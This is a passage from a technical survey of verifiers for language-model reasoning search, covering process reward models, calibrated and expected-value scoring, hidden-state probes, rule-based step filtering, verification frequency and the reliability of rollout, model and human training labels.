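| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, discriminative, 72 billion | about 344,000 | 78.3 |

With the same training data, writing an analysis before scoring raised F1 by 15 points. But a discriminative verifier of the same size, trained on about 15 times as much data, scored within two points of GenPRM with one analysis per step, so more labels can replace much of the reasoning. Most of GenPRM's gain came from the written analysis rather than the programs, since with eight analyses per step, F1 was 79.3 without the programs and 80.5 with them.

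Zhao and colleagues also plotted accuracy against tokens on the AMC 2023 math competition. Majority voting was more accurate at small token budgets, but GenPRM overtook it at large ones.

### Getting graded scores from written verdicts

When a verifier writes an analysis before judging, the probability it then gives to "Yes" is usually close to 0 or 1, even when the analysis is wrong. Khalifa and colleagues list this among ThinkPRM's limitations, along with a tendency to mark later steps wrong once the model has marked an earlier one wrong. Candidates the verifier accepts are hard to rank because their scores tend to be so close together.

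Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Reasoning*, trained a verifier to indicate uncertainty in its ratings. Their Explanatory Verifier, based on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, reads two solutions, writes an analysis and rates each solution from 0 to 10. Training converts a rating v into a probability that the solution is correct, p = 0.1 + 0.08v. The reward is ln p if the solution is correct and ln(1 − p) if it is wrong. A rating of 10 for a wrong solution therefore receives a reward of −2.30, while a rating of 5 receives −0.69 whether the solution is correct or wrong.

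Under this rule, the average reward is highest when p matches the actual probability that a solution is correct. If solutions of some kind are correct 70% of the time, the best choice is p = 0.7, which is a rating of 7.5. Ratings are slightly stretched as a result, so 10 is the best choice for anything at least 90% likely to be correct.

Before training, the verifier gave most solutions a 10, and about half the solutions at each rating were correct. After training, its ratings were spread across the scale and followed accuracy much more closely. The verifier also became better at recognising pairs in which both solutions were wrong. Voting fails in such cases, which are common on hard problems. When Qwen3-8B failed all 16 attempts at a problem, it tended to repeat the same wrong answer.

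Garg and colleagues used the verifier's ratings to decide when to stop generating solutions. The generator writes two solutions and continues only if the verifier rates both as wrong. This method was more accurate than majority voting when few solutions were allowed. When many were allowed, it was about as accurate and used as little as a third of the tokens. With a 32-billion-parameter generator on AIME 2025, it reached 77% accuracy with 75% of the tokens that voting used.

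A verifier can also give graded scores without training. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an ordinary language model that compares two attempts at a task and then scores each one. Normally the system keeps only the most probable score. Suppose the model gives one attempt a 90% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of a 4, and the other a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4. Both would normally receive a 5, but using the expected score instead separates them, at 4.9 and 4.6.

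Kwok and colleagues take this expected value on a 20-level scale and average it over repeated evaluations and separate criteria. For coding agents, the criteria are whether the attempt meets the specification, whether its output has the right form and whether its logs are free of errors. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the verifier and measured how often it scored the correct attempt in a pair higher than the incorrect one on tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of long command-line tasks.

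| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 score tokens instead of 1 | 73.1% | 77.5% | almost none |
| 16 evaluations instead of 1 | 74.7% | 77.4% | 16 times as many calls |
| 3 criteria instead of 1 | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% | 3 times as many calls |

The gains overlap, so they can't be added together. The finer scale gives the most improvement for its compute, because the model already produces the probabilities when it gives its score. Ordinary scores tied in 26.7% of comparisons, while expected values never tied. Expected values sometimes break a tie in favour of the wrong attempt. In one pair that the verifier evaluated 100 times, ordinary scores on a five-point scale favoured the correct attempt 12 times and tied 88 times. Breaking those ties at random would give about 56 correct choices. Expected values gave 69 on the same scale and 77 on the 20-level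 one. These tests measure only how well the scores rank attempts, although Kwok and colleagues call the finer scores better calibrated.

Choosing the best of many attempts by comparing every pair takes a lot of compute. Twenty attempts make 190 pairs, and the default settings of eight repetitions and three criteria require 24 evaluations per pair. Kwok and colleagues reduce the number of pairs with a tournament. Each attempt is first compared with two others, and then the remaining attempts are compared with the leaders. On Terminal-Bench with 20 attempts per task, a single attempt succeeded 52.6% of the time. Comparing all pairs raised the success rate to 67.4% with 13,111 comparisons in total, while a tournament with one leader reached 65.8% with 2,570.

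Using the verifier to choose among five attempts per task from a stronger agent raised success on Terminal-Bench from 83.1% to 86.5%. A perfect verifier would have reached 92.1%, so this one achieved a little over a third of the possible gain. On SWE-Bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs, it achieved about a quarter, raising success from 76.1% to 78.2% against a possible 84.4%. Majority voting, which did so well on math problems with little compute, is hard to apply here because two working programs rarely have identical text.

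The method needs the probabilities of the score tokens, which some companies do not release for their strongest models, so Kwok and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write the analysis and passed it to Gemini 2.5 Flash for scoring. A single evaluation of this kind ranked 80.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 74.9% for a single whole-number score from GPT-5.5 and 79.1% for the average of 16 such scores.

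## Cheaper verifiers and the accuracy they give up

Search systems can reduce the computation needed for verification in three main ways: scoring candidates from numbers the generator has already computed, rejecting some candidates with exact rules before calling the verifier, or calling the verifier less often. Some of the reductions below come from timed runs, while others are based on counted calls, estimated operations or a cost model.

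### Scoring from the generator's internal states

For every token, each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers called a *hidden state*, which the model uses to predict what comes next. A text-based verifier ignores the generator's hidden states and processes the solution again from its words. Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, trained a small network that scores solutions from the hidden states alone:

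1. While the generator writes, the system saves the last layer's hidden state at the end of each step. The three-step bakery solution yields three hidden states, each with 2,048 numbers if the generator has 1.7 billion parameters.
2. HSRM compresses each hidden state to 256 numbers.
3. A two-layer transformer, a tiny version of the network inside a language model, combines information from all the steps.
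4. HSRM averages the results and converts the average into one score for the whole solution.

The network has 2.1 to 3.4 million parameters, depending on the generator. Assuming two operations per parameter for each token or hidden state, a 7-billion-parameter verifier needs 14 trillion operations to process a 1,000-token solution. HSRM needs about 42 million to process ten hidden states, roughly 300,000 times fewer. Li and Zhu also estimate a gap of about five orders of magnitude, but they did not time either verifier.

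To train HSRM, they sampled 64 solutions per problem and marked each one by its final answer. For every pair of a correct and a wrong solution to the same problem, the loss is

ln(1 + e^−(score of correct − score of wrong)).

If the correct solution scores 2 and the wrong one scores 1, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.31. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same loss as 2 and 1, because only the difference counts. HSRM's scores can therefore rank solutions to one problem, but they are not probabilities. Li and Zhu also trained the same network with a loss that produces probabilities. Best-of-8 accuracy fell from 85.9% to 83.9% on GSM8K and from 66.9% to 66.6% on MATH problems. The MATH difference is well within the variation between training runs.

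The main tests used best-of-8 selection with four sizes of Qwen3 generator on four math benchmarks. HSRM matched or beat a text-based verifier of 55 million parameters in 15 of the 16 combinations. It scored about the same as Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on GSM8K but lower on the harder benchmarks, with the largest gap on AIME. HSRM also beat the 55-million-parameter verifier in all six tests with Llama generators, by 3.1 to 8.1 percentage points.

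HSRM faces a tougher comparison with scores that need no training, such as the total log-probability of the generator's words or the length of the solution. Li and Zhu picked the best such score separately for each of the 16 combinations, which favours the simple scores. HSRM won 12 times, tied twice and lost twice, and eight of its wins were by less than one point. Simple scores can therefore achieve much of what HSRM does on these benchmarks with almost no extra computation, although no single one was best everywhere.

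HSRM works only with the generator that supplied its training data, because another model's hidden states have different meanings and often a different length. It also has trouble with generators that reason at length before answering, since the hidden states from that reasoning may reflect ideas that the final answer doesn't use. With a 4-billion-parameter generator of this kind, HSRM ranked the correct solution above the wrong one in 67% of pairs when it read the whole solutions and in 88% when it read only the final write-ups. Best-of-8 accuracy rose only from 86.3% to 87.0%.

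### Step scores from a probe

HSRM scores only finished solutions. In *ReProbe*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) trained a network of under 10 million parameters to score each step. It reads internal data for every token in a step, averages the results over the step and outputs a probability that the step is correct. One version uses hidden states from all layers, and another uses the generator's word probabilities and attention weights, which determine how strongly each token draws on earlier ones.

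A larger model or the generator itself produced the training labels by marking the steps of about 32,000 solutions, given the correct answers. Wrong steps were rare, so Ni and colleagues gave them extra weight in the loss. This helps the probe detect errors but pushes its probabilities away from the true frequencies.

With Qwen3-8B as the generator, the best version of ReProbe was slightly worse than the best 7-billion-parameter PRM at detecting wrong steps in mathematics, averaging 0.50 to the PRM's 0.51 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It did better on planning and general-knowledge questions, which neither had trained on, averaging 0.67 to the PRM's 0.60. Ni and colleagues found that ReProbe was 2.6 to 25 times faster than the PRMs.

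In beam search with five prefixes and five continuations of each, the four versions of ReProbe averaged 70.0% to 76.6% accuracy across seven benchmarks. Two strong PRMs averaged 70.7% and 71.6%. Three versions scored higher than both PRMs and the fourth scored lower, so the gain depends on choosing the right internal data and labels.

ReProbe's results were weaker for generators that reason at length. With a 32-billion-parameter generator, it scored 0.63 at detecting wrong steps in mathematics, while the best PRM scored 0.75. In best-of-10 selection with a 1.7-billion-parameter generator, ReProbe's average accuracy was 60.6% and the best PRM's was 63.0%. Choosing the solution with the most probable words also gave 60.6%.

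A simple formula combining ReProbe's score with a PRM's detected errors better than either score alone on all three math benchmarks. On MATH, for example, the combination scored 0.61, compared with 0.59 for the PRM alone. But using both removes the reduction in computation that ReProbe offers by itself, because the PRM still has to process every candidate.

### Comparing many solutions at once

The small verifier in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* reads hidden states from all the solutions together, so it can account for how much they agree. Other small verifiers score each solution separately. Whenever a solution reaches the word "Wait", the system prompts the generator for the answer it would give at that point. A single transformer layer then compares this answer's hidden states with those of the other answers so far, including earlier answers in the same solution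 and matching answers in others, and outputs a probability that the answer is correct.

The researchers timed it on AIME problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter generator on one A6000 GPU. The table gives average seconds per problem when every solution runs to completion. The probe is a two-layer network that reads one hidden state per answer.

| Solutions in parallel | Writing | Scoring with probe | Scoring with multi-sequence verifier | Scoring with 7-billion-parameter PRM |
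|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54.3 | 0.0008 | 0.4 | 7.4 |
| 16 | 64.2 | 0.003 | 2.3 | 29.6 |
| 64 | 135.4 | 0.01 | 23.2 | 118.5 |

With 64 solutions, the complete run took 135.7 seconds with the probe, 158.9 with the multi-sequence verifier and 254.2 with the PRM. The multi-sequence verifier's time rose tenfold between 16 and 64 solutions because it has to compare each answer with more of the others. Splitting a large pool into groups of 64 limits this growth.

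The multi-sequence verifier took longer than the probe but gave better scores. When the verifiers scored only final answers on AIME, the mean squared error of its probabilities was about half the probe's. In best-of-64 on AMC 12, a high-school competition, it reached 58.7% accuracy, compared with 55.2% for the PRM, but only the multi-sequence verifier had been trained on solutions from this generator. With fewer than 16 solutions, it had no consistent advantage over verifiers that score each solution separately.

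Better probabilities can also save generation time, because the system can stop generating all the solutions as soon as one answer's probability passes a threshold. On MATH, this let the multi-sequence verifier match the best accuracy of the other verifiers with less than half the tokens.

Scoring only the final answers is faster still. It took 0.006 seconds for 16 solutions, while a generative verifier that read all 16 and picked one took about 130 seconds. The multi-sequence verifier was also more accurate on all five benchmarks, with 46.2% on AIME compared with the generative verifier's 35.6%. However, the generative verifier was the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as the generator, and a stronger one might have chosen better.

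### Steering a generative verifier

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, improve a single analysis of each candidate by changing the generative verifier's hidden states as it writes, instead of sampling several analyses.

VerifySteer makes a verifier stricter or more lenient by adding a direction to its hidden states. The stricter direction comes from analyses of flawed solutions. VerifySteer averages the hidden states at the paragraph break just before the verifier judges the wrong step, separately for analyses that go on to reject the step and those that accept it. The difference between the two averages is the stricter direction. A second direction, from analyses of correct solutions, makes the verifier more lenient. VerifySteer uses a small network to estimate whether a solution is correct and chooses a direction based on that estimate. It adds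 the direction only at paragraph breaks where the hidden state does not already point that way.

The table compares F1 scores and estimated compute, in trillions of operations per solution checked. Hard2Verify consists of solutions to recent olympiad and Putnam problems.

| Verifier and test | One analysis | Vote over several analyses | VerifySteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, ProcessBench | 25.1 for 3.2 | 26.0 for 12.7 | 29.7 for 3.5 |
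| Qwen3-8B, ProcessBench | 69.9 for 21.3 | 72.2 for 84.1 | 72.3 for 21.2 |
| Qwen3-8B with long reasoning, Hard2Verify | 29.1 for 69.6 | 31.2 for 545 | 33.4 for 77.7 |

VerifySteer used about a quarter of the compute of a four-analysis vote and a seventh of the compute of an eight-analysis vote. Zhou and colleagues calculated these figures from token counts and did not time the runs. On Hard2Verify, VerifySteer's higher F1 came with more false alarms. It accepted 76.2% of the correct solutions, while the eight-analysis vote accepted 92.1%, but it located the error in 21.5% of the flawed solutions, compared with 18.8% for the vote.

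### Rejecting candidates with exact rules

An ordinary program can detect wrong arithmetic with certainty, using less compute than a PRM. In *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (Zi, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the generator writes each step in a fixed format that names the operation, its inputs and the result. A program repeats the calculation, checks that the units match and rejects the step if either check fails. The PRM scores only the remaining candidates.

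In the bakery problem, the program would reject "48 − 30 = 28". It would pass "48 ÷ 6 = 8", which is correct arithmetic but leaves out the sold rolls, so the PRM has to catch that error. Zi and colleagues trained their PRM on such cases. They took correct steps, swapped in a wrong formula or quantity and recalculated the result. In one problem, the goal is to find the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 3 m/s, but the altered step correctly calculates its momentum instead.

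If the generator proposes k next steps for a prefix and the program rejects a share r of them, the cost of scoring falls from k · C to

(1 − r) · k · C,

where C is the cost of one PRM call. The formula treats the program's own work as free, which is nearly true. Zi and colleagues then measured calls and run time in beam search, relative to a general PRM with a beam of 8:

| Method | Beam | PRM calls | Run time | Accuracy on MATH |
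|---|---|---|---|---|
| General PRM | 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 81.0% |
| Rules, then PRM | 8 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 82.6% |
| Rules, then PRM | 11 | 0.99 | 1.04 | 83.8% |
| General PRM | 16 | 2.00 | 1.95 | 82.3% |
| Rules, then PRM | 16 | 1.44 | 1.50 | 84.2% |
| Rules, then PRM | 22 | 1.98 | 2.05 | 85.6% |

The program rejected 28% of candidates, so the PRM calls for a beam of 16 are enough for a beam of about 22 (16 ÷ 0.72). The beam of 22 was 3.3 points more accurate than the general PRM and took about 5% more time. Zi and colleagues also describe a beam of 28 with a gain of 4.5 points on the same budget, but that would require the program to reject 43% of candidates.

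Scoring took about 28% of the run time in the beam search that Jeong and colleagues timed, so rejecting 28% of the candidates would save only about 8% of the total time. The rules would also reject fewer candidates if the generator made fewer arithmetic errors.

The rules and the PRM depend on each other. In best-of-8 on MATH, the specially trained PRM reached 83.1% with the rules but only 78.5% without them, below the general PRM's 81.0%. The rules also need problems that fit the format. The program could not judge 4.2% of operations in algebra and calculus, 26.1% on AIME and 38.5% in geometry. The PRM has to score those steps alone, which reduces the saving. Errors also come from the language model that extracts the given quantities from the question, which got all of them right for 95.2% of problems.

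### Scoring every few steps

Many PRM scores hardly change from one step to the next. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that for one PRM, more than half of the differences between scores two steps apart were below 1% of the score range. The paper therefore modifies beam search to call the verifier once every g steps. After each pruning, the generator extends each surviving prefix by g − 1 steps without branching, then writes several alternatives for the next step. The verifier scores these alternatives.

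With B₁ prefixes kept, B₂ alternatives for each and solutions of L steps, the search makes

B₁ · B₂ · L/g verifier calls

and the generator writes

B₁ · (g − 1 + B₂) · L/g steps.

The 24-step search from the second section keeps 8 prefixes and tries 8 extensions of each. With g = 3, it makes 512 calls instead of 1,536, a 67% reduction. The generator writes 640 steps instead of 1,536 because it branches only a third as often. A verifier that stores its earlier states would still read all 640 steps, so its compute would fall by only 58%.

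How often to call the verifier depended on the generator:

- Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a strong math model, did best with g = 3 on 500 MATH problems. It reached about 88% with a quarter of the operations that ordinary beam search needed for 87.5%.
- Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with a larger verifier, did best with g = 2 and got worse at g = 4.
- Llama-3.2-3B, which has no special math training, did best on MATH with a call after every step.

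Longer intervals also worked better at large budgets than at small ones, where early pruning matters more. With plenty of compute, a 7-billion-parameter verifier called every second step gave higher accuracy than a 1.5-billion-parameter one called after every step. These comparisons are based on operation counts, but longer intervals also reduced the measured time both models took during the search.

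### A cost model for how often to check

Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi (2026), in *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling*, tried to derive the best frequency from a formula. Their model, GRACE, uses a number f between 0, for one check of the finished solution, and 1, for a check after every step. If writing a solution costs G and checking it costs c₀ + c₁f, a budget C pays for

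N = C / (G + c₀ + c₁f)

solutions. Suppose the budget is 1,000, writing costs 10, c₀ is 1 and c₁ is 9. The system can afford 90 solutions with one check each or 50 with a check after every step. More frequent checks make the verifier more accurate, by assumption, but leave fewer solutions to choose from. The best f is the point where these two effects balance.

From this, Krasniqi and colleagues derive a budget above which frequent checks are better. The result requires the verifier's accuracy to rise linearly with f and the success rate to have a single smooth peak. The model also counts every solution as written in full, so it leaves out what beam search saves by pruning early.

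Taken literally, the formula also contradicts the conclusion Krasniqi and colleagues draw from it, that frequent checks become worthwhile sooner on hard problems. They define difficulty as the chance that a single solution is correct, so a higher number means an easier problem. Their threshold falls as this number rises, which implies that frequent checks become worthwhile sooner on easy problems.

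Their experiments suggest the opposite. On hard MATH problems, beam search with a PRM scored higher than best-of-N with an ORM, 43.8% to 41.2% with 4 candidates and 63.1% to 55.4% with 32. On easy problems, the ORM scored higher, 88.3% to 85.7% with 4 candidates and 89.7% to 87.4% with 32. If 32 candidates were enough to reach the threshold, the order on easy problems should have reversed, but it did not.

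A version that estimates each problem's difficulty and sets f accordingly reached 78.5% on the 500 MATH problems, compared with 76.1% for the best fixed method. On AIME it led by 36.7% to 33.3%, a difference of one problem out of 30. Krasniqi and colleagues equalised the budgets by the number of tokens generated, which leaves out the computation used for checking, so the saving in verification is derived rather than measured.

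### Spending calls where the choice is uncertain

A fixed interval treats every point in a solution alike, although some choices of next step are easy and others are hard. Qu (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure*, varies the number of verifier calls from step to step. Simple rules first remove candidates that use undefined symbols or contradict known facts. A cheaper scorer then ranks the rest by their estimated distance from the goal and by how likely the verifier is to accept them. The verifier checks only the top k, where

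k = k₀ · (1 + β(σ/σ̄ − 1)),

within a fixed minimum and maximum. Here σ is the spread of the cheap scores at this point, σ̄ is the typical spread, and k₀ and β are constants. If k₀ is 4 and β is 1, a spread twice the typical one leads to 8 calls and a spread half as large leads to 2. Qu uses the spread as a sign of uncertainty, but this is debatable, since a wide spread can also mean that one candidate is clearly the best.

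Qu tested the method on 500 MATH problems with a 1-billion-parameter Llama generator and a PRM, adding the parts in turn:

| Method | Verifier calls per problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Verify every candidate | 64 | 45.0% |
| Rules first | 58 | 47.6% |
| Rules and distance ranking, fixed k | 54 | 51.8% |
| Full method | 44.8 | 55.2% |

Ordinary beam search also reached 51.8%, with 64 calls. The full method used 30% fewer, not the 44% given in the paper's abstract. Its last step adds both the varying k and the learned part of the ranking, so the results don't show how much of the gain comes from concentrating calls where the choice is uncertain.

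Qu counted calls and did not time the search. The count leaves out the compute that the lightweight scorer uses to run the generator's network on each state and candidate, which produces the numbers it ranks by. This extra compute would be relatively small if the verifier were much larger than the 1-billion-parameter generator, but it could cancel much of the 30% saving if the two were similar in size.

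## What counts as correct when a verifier is trained

What a verifier's score predicts depends on what its training labels record. Developers use four kinds of label: human judgements of each step, the share of rollouts that succeed, another model's verdicts, and a check of the final answer. These can disagree about the same text. Suppose a generator solves the bakery problem like this:

1. "4 × 12 = 48 rolls"
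2. "48 − 30 = 28 rolls left"
3. "18 ÷ 6 = 3 bags"

Step 2 is wrong, but step 3 uses the right number and the final answer, 3, is correct. A human annotator marks step 2 as wrong. If six of ten rollouts from the end of step 2 reach the correct answer, the step's rollout label is 0.6. A model asked to judge the step may or may not flag the error. A final-answer check marks the whole solution correct.

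### How each label is made

Human annotators judge the steps of a solution in order and can stop at the first mistake. This takes a lot of expert time, and a right-or-wrong mark doesn't record whether a correct step makes progress.

The generator completes each prefix of a solution several times, and a program compares the final answers of these rollouts with the known answer. With eight rollouts per step, a ten-step solution needs 80. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls this much computation prohibitive for checking solutions that already have the right answer. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a binary search that finds the first error in a wrong solution with fewer rollouts. It runs rollouts from the middle of the solution. If any reach the known answer, the search continues in the second half,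 and otherwise in the first. Four checks are enough for ten steps, provided that no rollout recovers from a mistake.

**Another model's judgment.** Zhang and colleagues had a general model of 72 billion parameters judge every step of 860,000 solutions. This needs no rollouts, but the verifier also learns the judge's systematic errors. A judge that sees only part of the evidence tends to accept failures. *OSReward* (2026) tested eight models as judges of agents that operate a computer, and 88% of their errors were *false positives*, or failed attempts that they accepted. On tasks longer than 16 steps, the false-positive rate rose from 0.20 to 0.37 because the judges saw only the last five screenshots, which can't show whether the agent completed a long task.

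**Final-answer or test check.** A program compares the answer with a reference or runs the generated code on test inputs, then gives the whole solution one label. The check misses faulty reasoning behind a right answer and bugs the tests don't trigger. It also depends on the reference being right. Ding and colleagues found that adding some synthetic problem sets made their verifier worse, and they suspect many of those problems were unsolvable or had wrong reference answers.

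### What six successes out of ten measure

A rollout label estimates the continuation value q. With N rollouts its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, is

√(q(1 − q)/N).

If six of ten rollouts succeed, the standard error of the estimated success rate is about √(0.6 × 0.4/10) = 0.15, so the true value could easily be 0.45 or 0.75. Halving the standard error takes four times as many rollouts.

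Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction*, prove that no unbiased estimate from the same rollouts has a smaller variance than the ordinary estimate. They reduce the variance further by adding rollouts from the next step, which developers have usually sampled already. Those rollouts also help estimate the value of the current step, because the value of a prefix is the average value of the prefixes that the generator might produce next. In a simulation, combining the two made eight rollouts about as precise as ten. On 500 MATH problems, a verifier trained on the combined labels was 2.2 points more accurate in best-of-32 than one trained on the ordinary labels.

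More rollouts can't remove the label's dependence on the generator. If a stronger generator corrected the 28 in step 2 and succeeded nine times out of ten, the label would be 0.9 instead of 0.6, even though the step contains the same error.

Developers also have to decide what to do with the share of successes. A *soft label* is the share itself. A *hard label* calls a step correct if any rollout succeeds, and its meaning is less obvious. With eight rollouts, the probability of at least one success is

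1 − (1 − q)⁸.

A verifier perfectly calibrated to hard labels would therefore score a prefix 0.57 when the generator finishes it correctly 10% of the time, and 0.94 when it does so 30% of the time. These scores are neither continuation values nor probabilities that the step is correct.

*From Static to Dynamic* (2025) trains on soft labels because they preserve the uncertainty in the estimates. Zhang and colleagues prefer hard labels. They argue that a step is either correct or not, and that soft labels give many correct steps values below 1, which makes them harder to tell from wrong ones. In their experiments, the two kinds of label did about equally well on noisy data, and hard labels did much better after filtering. Requiring more than one success in eight before calling a step correct made the results worse. These experiments measured how well the verifier found errors and picked right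 answers, but not how closely its scores matched the generator's chance of success, which is what soft labels are for.

### How often rollout labels are wrong

Ding and colleagues compared rollout labels with the human labels in *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which mark the first wrong step in 3,400 solutions. They ran eight rollouts per step and took the first step with no successful rollouts as the first error. The rollout labels differed from the human labels for 56.2% of solutions with Llama-3.1-8B as the generator and 51.8% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

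Rollout labels can mark the error too early or too late. They mark it too early when the generator often fails even from a correct prefix. If it succeeds only 10% of the time, all eight rollouts fail in 43% of cases, and a correct step is labeled "wrong". They mark it too late when the generator repairs a mistake, as in the bakery example. For the Qwen model, late labels were concentrated on problems that it usually solved. A better generator also repairs more errors, so its labels are not necessarily better.

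Ding and colleagues' method, SCAN, uses wrong solutions only from problems that the generator solves fairly often. It also softens the labels of the steps just before the apparent error. Each label is the generator's success rate from that step divided by its success rate on the bare question, capped at 1. If the generator solves a problem half the time, a step from which it still succeeds half the time gets a label of 1, and a step from which it succeeds a quarter of the time gets 0.5. This moves the label from continuation value towards step correctness. Disagreement with human labels fell to 19.1% for Llama and 29.4% for Qwen, though part of that drop probably comes from leaving out the problems on which rollouts are least reliable.

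Zhang and colleagues measured what the choice of label does to the finished verifier. They trained PRMs of 7 billion parameters on different labels and tested them on ProcessBench and in best-of-8 on seven benchmarks:

| Source of labels | Training solutions | F1 on ProcessBench | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts (new data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
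| Verdicts of a 72-billion-parameter model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human judgement | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The rollout labels and the model verdicts in the middle rows cover the same solutions, so differences in the solutions don't affect that comparison. The human labels cover different solutions, from Lightman and colleagues' dataset. Rollout labels worked best on the easy problems of GSM8K, with an F1 of 74.0 compared with 68.2 for human labels. On olympiad problems from Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on the new rollout labels accepted only 54% of the correct solutions and located 12% of the errors. The PRM trained on human labels accepted 86% and located 30%. The early labels that Ding and colleagues describe would produce this result, since a PRM trained on them learns to reject correct steps on hard problems.

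Zhang and colleagues combined the two sources by keeping only the solutions for which the rollouts and the judging model agreed on the position of the first error, about 40% of the total. A PRM trained on these was much better at finding errors than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as good as one trained on all the judging model's verdicts. SCAN used no judging model, but a 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on 197,000 of its cleaned labels reached an F1 of 59.1, slightly above the result for human labels.

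### Whether the usual labels suit a search

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Supervised Value Models for Enhancing Mathematical Problem-Solving Capabilities of Large Language Models*, argue that neither ORMs nor PRMs, as usually trained, predict well which prefixes will succeed. If a correct and a wrong solution share their first three steps, an ORM's training labels for those steps are 1 in the correct solution and 0 in the wrong one, so the ORM learns their value only indirectly. When a PRM is trained on rollouts, one wrong number at the end of a step gives the entire step a label of 0, including the sound reasoning before it, so the PRM learns to underrate steps that begin the same way.

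They illustrate this with a triathlon problem in which Jon finishes in 170 minutes and beats James by 10, so James takes 180. The ORM scored two wrong steps, which put James's time at 160 minutes, at 0.91 and two correct steps below 0.18. The PRM scored the correct steps at 0.65 and 0.66 and the wrong ones at 0.66 and 0.71, so a beam search that kept the two highest-scoring steps would have kept at least one wrong step.

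An alternative, the token-supervised value model (TVM), labels each token with the share of correct answers among all sampled solutions that begin with exactly the same text up to that token. This needs no extra rollouts, but once a solution's text differs from every other sample, the label is just that solution's own outcome.

The argument is weaker for ORMs than for PRMs. The average of an ORM's 0 and 1 labels for a shared prefix is exactly the TVM's label, and a model trained to minimise squared error learns that average. The ORM and the TVM therefore have the same ideal output, and TVM labels only make the training signal less noisy. Accordingly, the measured gain is small. The typical error in estimating continuation values fell from 0.281 to 0.258 with one generator and from 0.247 to 0.241 with another.

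For PRMs the evidence comes from using the same verifiers in two ways. The table gives accuracy in percent on 500 MATH problems:

| Verifier | Mistral 7B, best-of-256 | Mistral 7B, beam search | Llama 3 8B, best-of-256 | Llama 3 8B, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORM | 36.4 | 36.8 | 43.8 | 42.4 |
| PRM | 37.3 | 36.8 | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| TVM | 37.4 | 39.3 | 43.4 | 45.0 |

The PRM ranked finished solutions better than the ORM but lost that advantage in beam search, where the TVM was clearly best. The beam search kept 10 of 40 candidates and used about a sixth of the compute of best-of-256, so the smaller budget may partly explain the PRM's lower accuracy there. The comparison between verifiers within each search is fair, but it covers only PRMs trained on rollout labels like Math-Shepherd's, and PRMs trained on human or filtered labels might have done better.

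### Right answers from wrong reasoning

In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of labels, the PRM that was best at finding errors had the lowest best-of-8 accuracy of the three main PRMs. They attribute this to solutions like the bakery example, which reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Best-of-N tests check only the final answer, so a PRM scores lower if it rejects such a solution than if it overlooks the fault.

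Many PRMs overlook wrong steps in solutions that reach the right answer. ProcessBench includes 259 such solutions to Omni-MATH problems. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels located the error in 1.2% of them, and one trained on human labels did so in 28.2%. The PRM that Zhang and colleagues released, trained on filtered labels, reached 56.0%. SCAN doesn't address this problem, because it treats every step as correct if the solution's answer is right.

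Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people read solutions with correct final answers step by step. The readers ignored trivial slips and looked for skipped reasoning, logical errors, miscalculations and misunderstood concepts. One solution, which had to find the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1, gave the sum as 3.318 instead of 3.847 but still reached the right answer, 3. Another outlined seven steps for a competition problem, then stated the answer without carrying out any of them.

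The share of correct answers that had faulty reasoning rose with problem difficulty. For a 72-billion-parameter math model, it was much lower on MATH than on harder competition problems. The share also depended on the type of generator. On AIME, it was lower for a 1.5-billion-parameter math model than for a 70-billion-parameter general model, which skipped steps and made logical errors more often.

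Wang and colleagues tested best-of-N, weighted voting, a form of beam search and Monte Carlo tree search, with up to 256 samples. Accuracy generally rose with the number of samples, whether they counted all right answers or only those with sound reasoning, but the gap between the two measures remained. GPT-4o and two large open models were poor at spotting the faulty solutions, so they could not replace the human readers.

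These generators did not reason at length before answering. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) tested stronger generators on 32 questions that a weaker model had answered correctly only through wrong reasoning. Of GPT-5-thinking's 29 right answers, 4 relied on faulty reasoning, as did 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude 4 Sonnet with thinking and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. The questions were chosen to provoke the problem, so the rates on ordinary questions are probably lower.

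### The ceiling from incomplete tests

Programmers check code with unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A search can use them as its verifier by sampling programs until one passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, argue that if the tests sometimes accept wrong programs, more sampling cannot raise the accuracy of this procedure above a fixed limit.

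The ceiling follows from three probabilities. Let r be the chance that a sampled program is correct, a the chance that the tests accept a correct program, and f the chance that they accept a wrong one. Each sample then has three possible results:

- The tests accept a correct program, with probability ra.
- They accept a wrong program, with probability (1 − r)f.
- They reject the program, and the system samples again.

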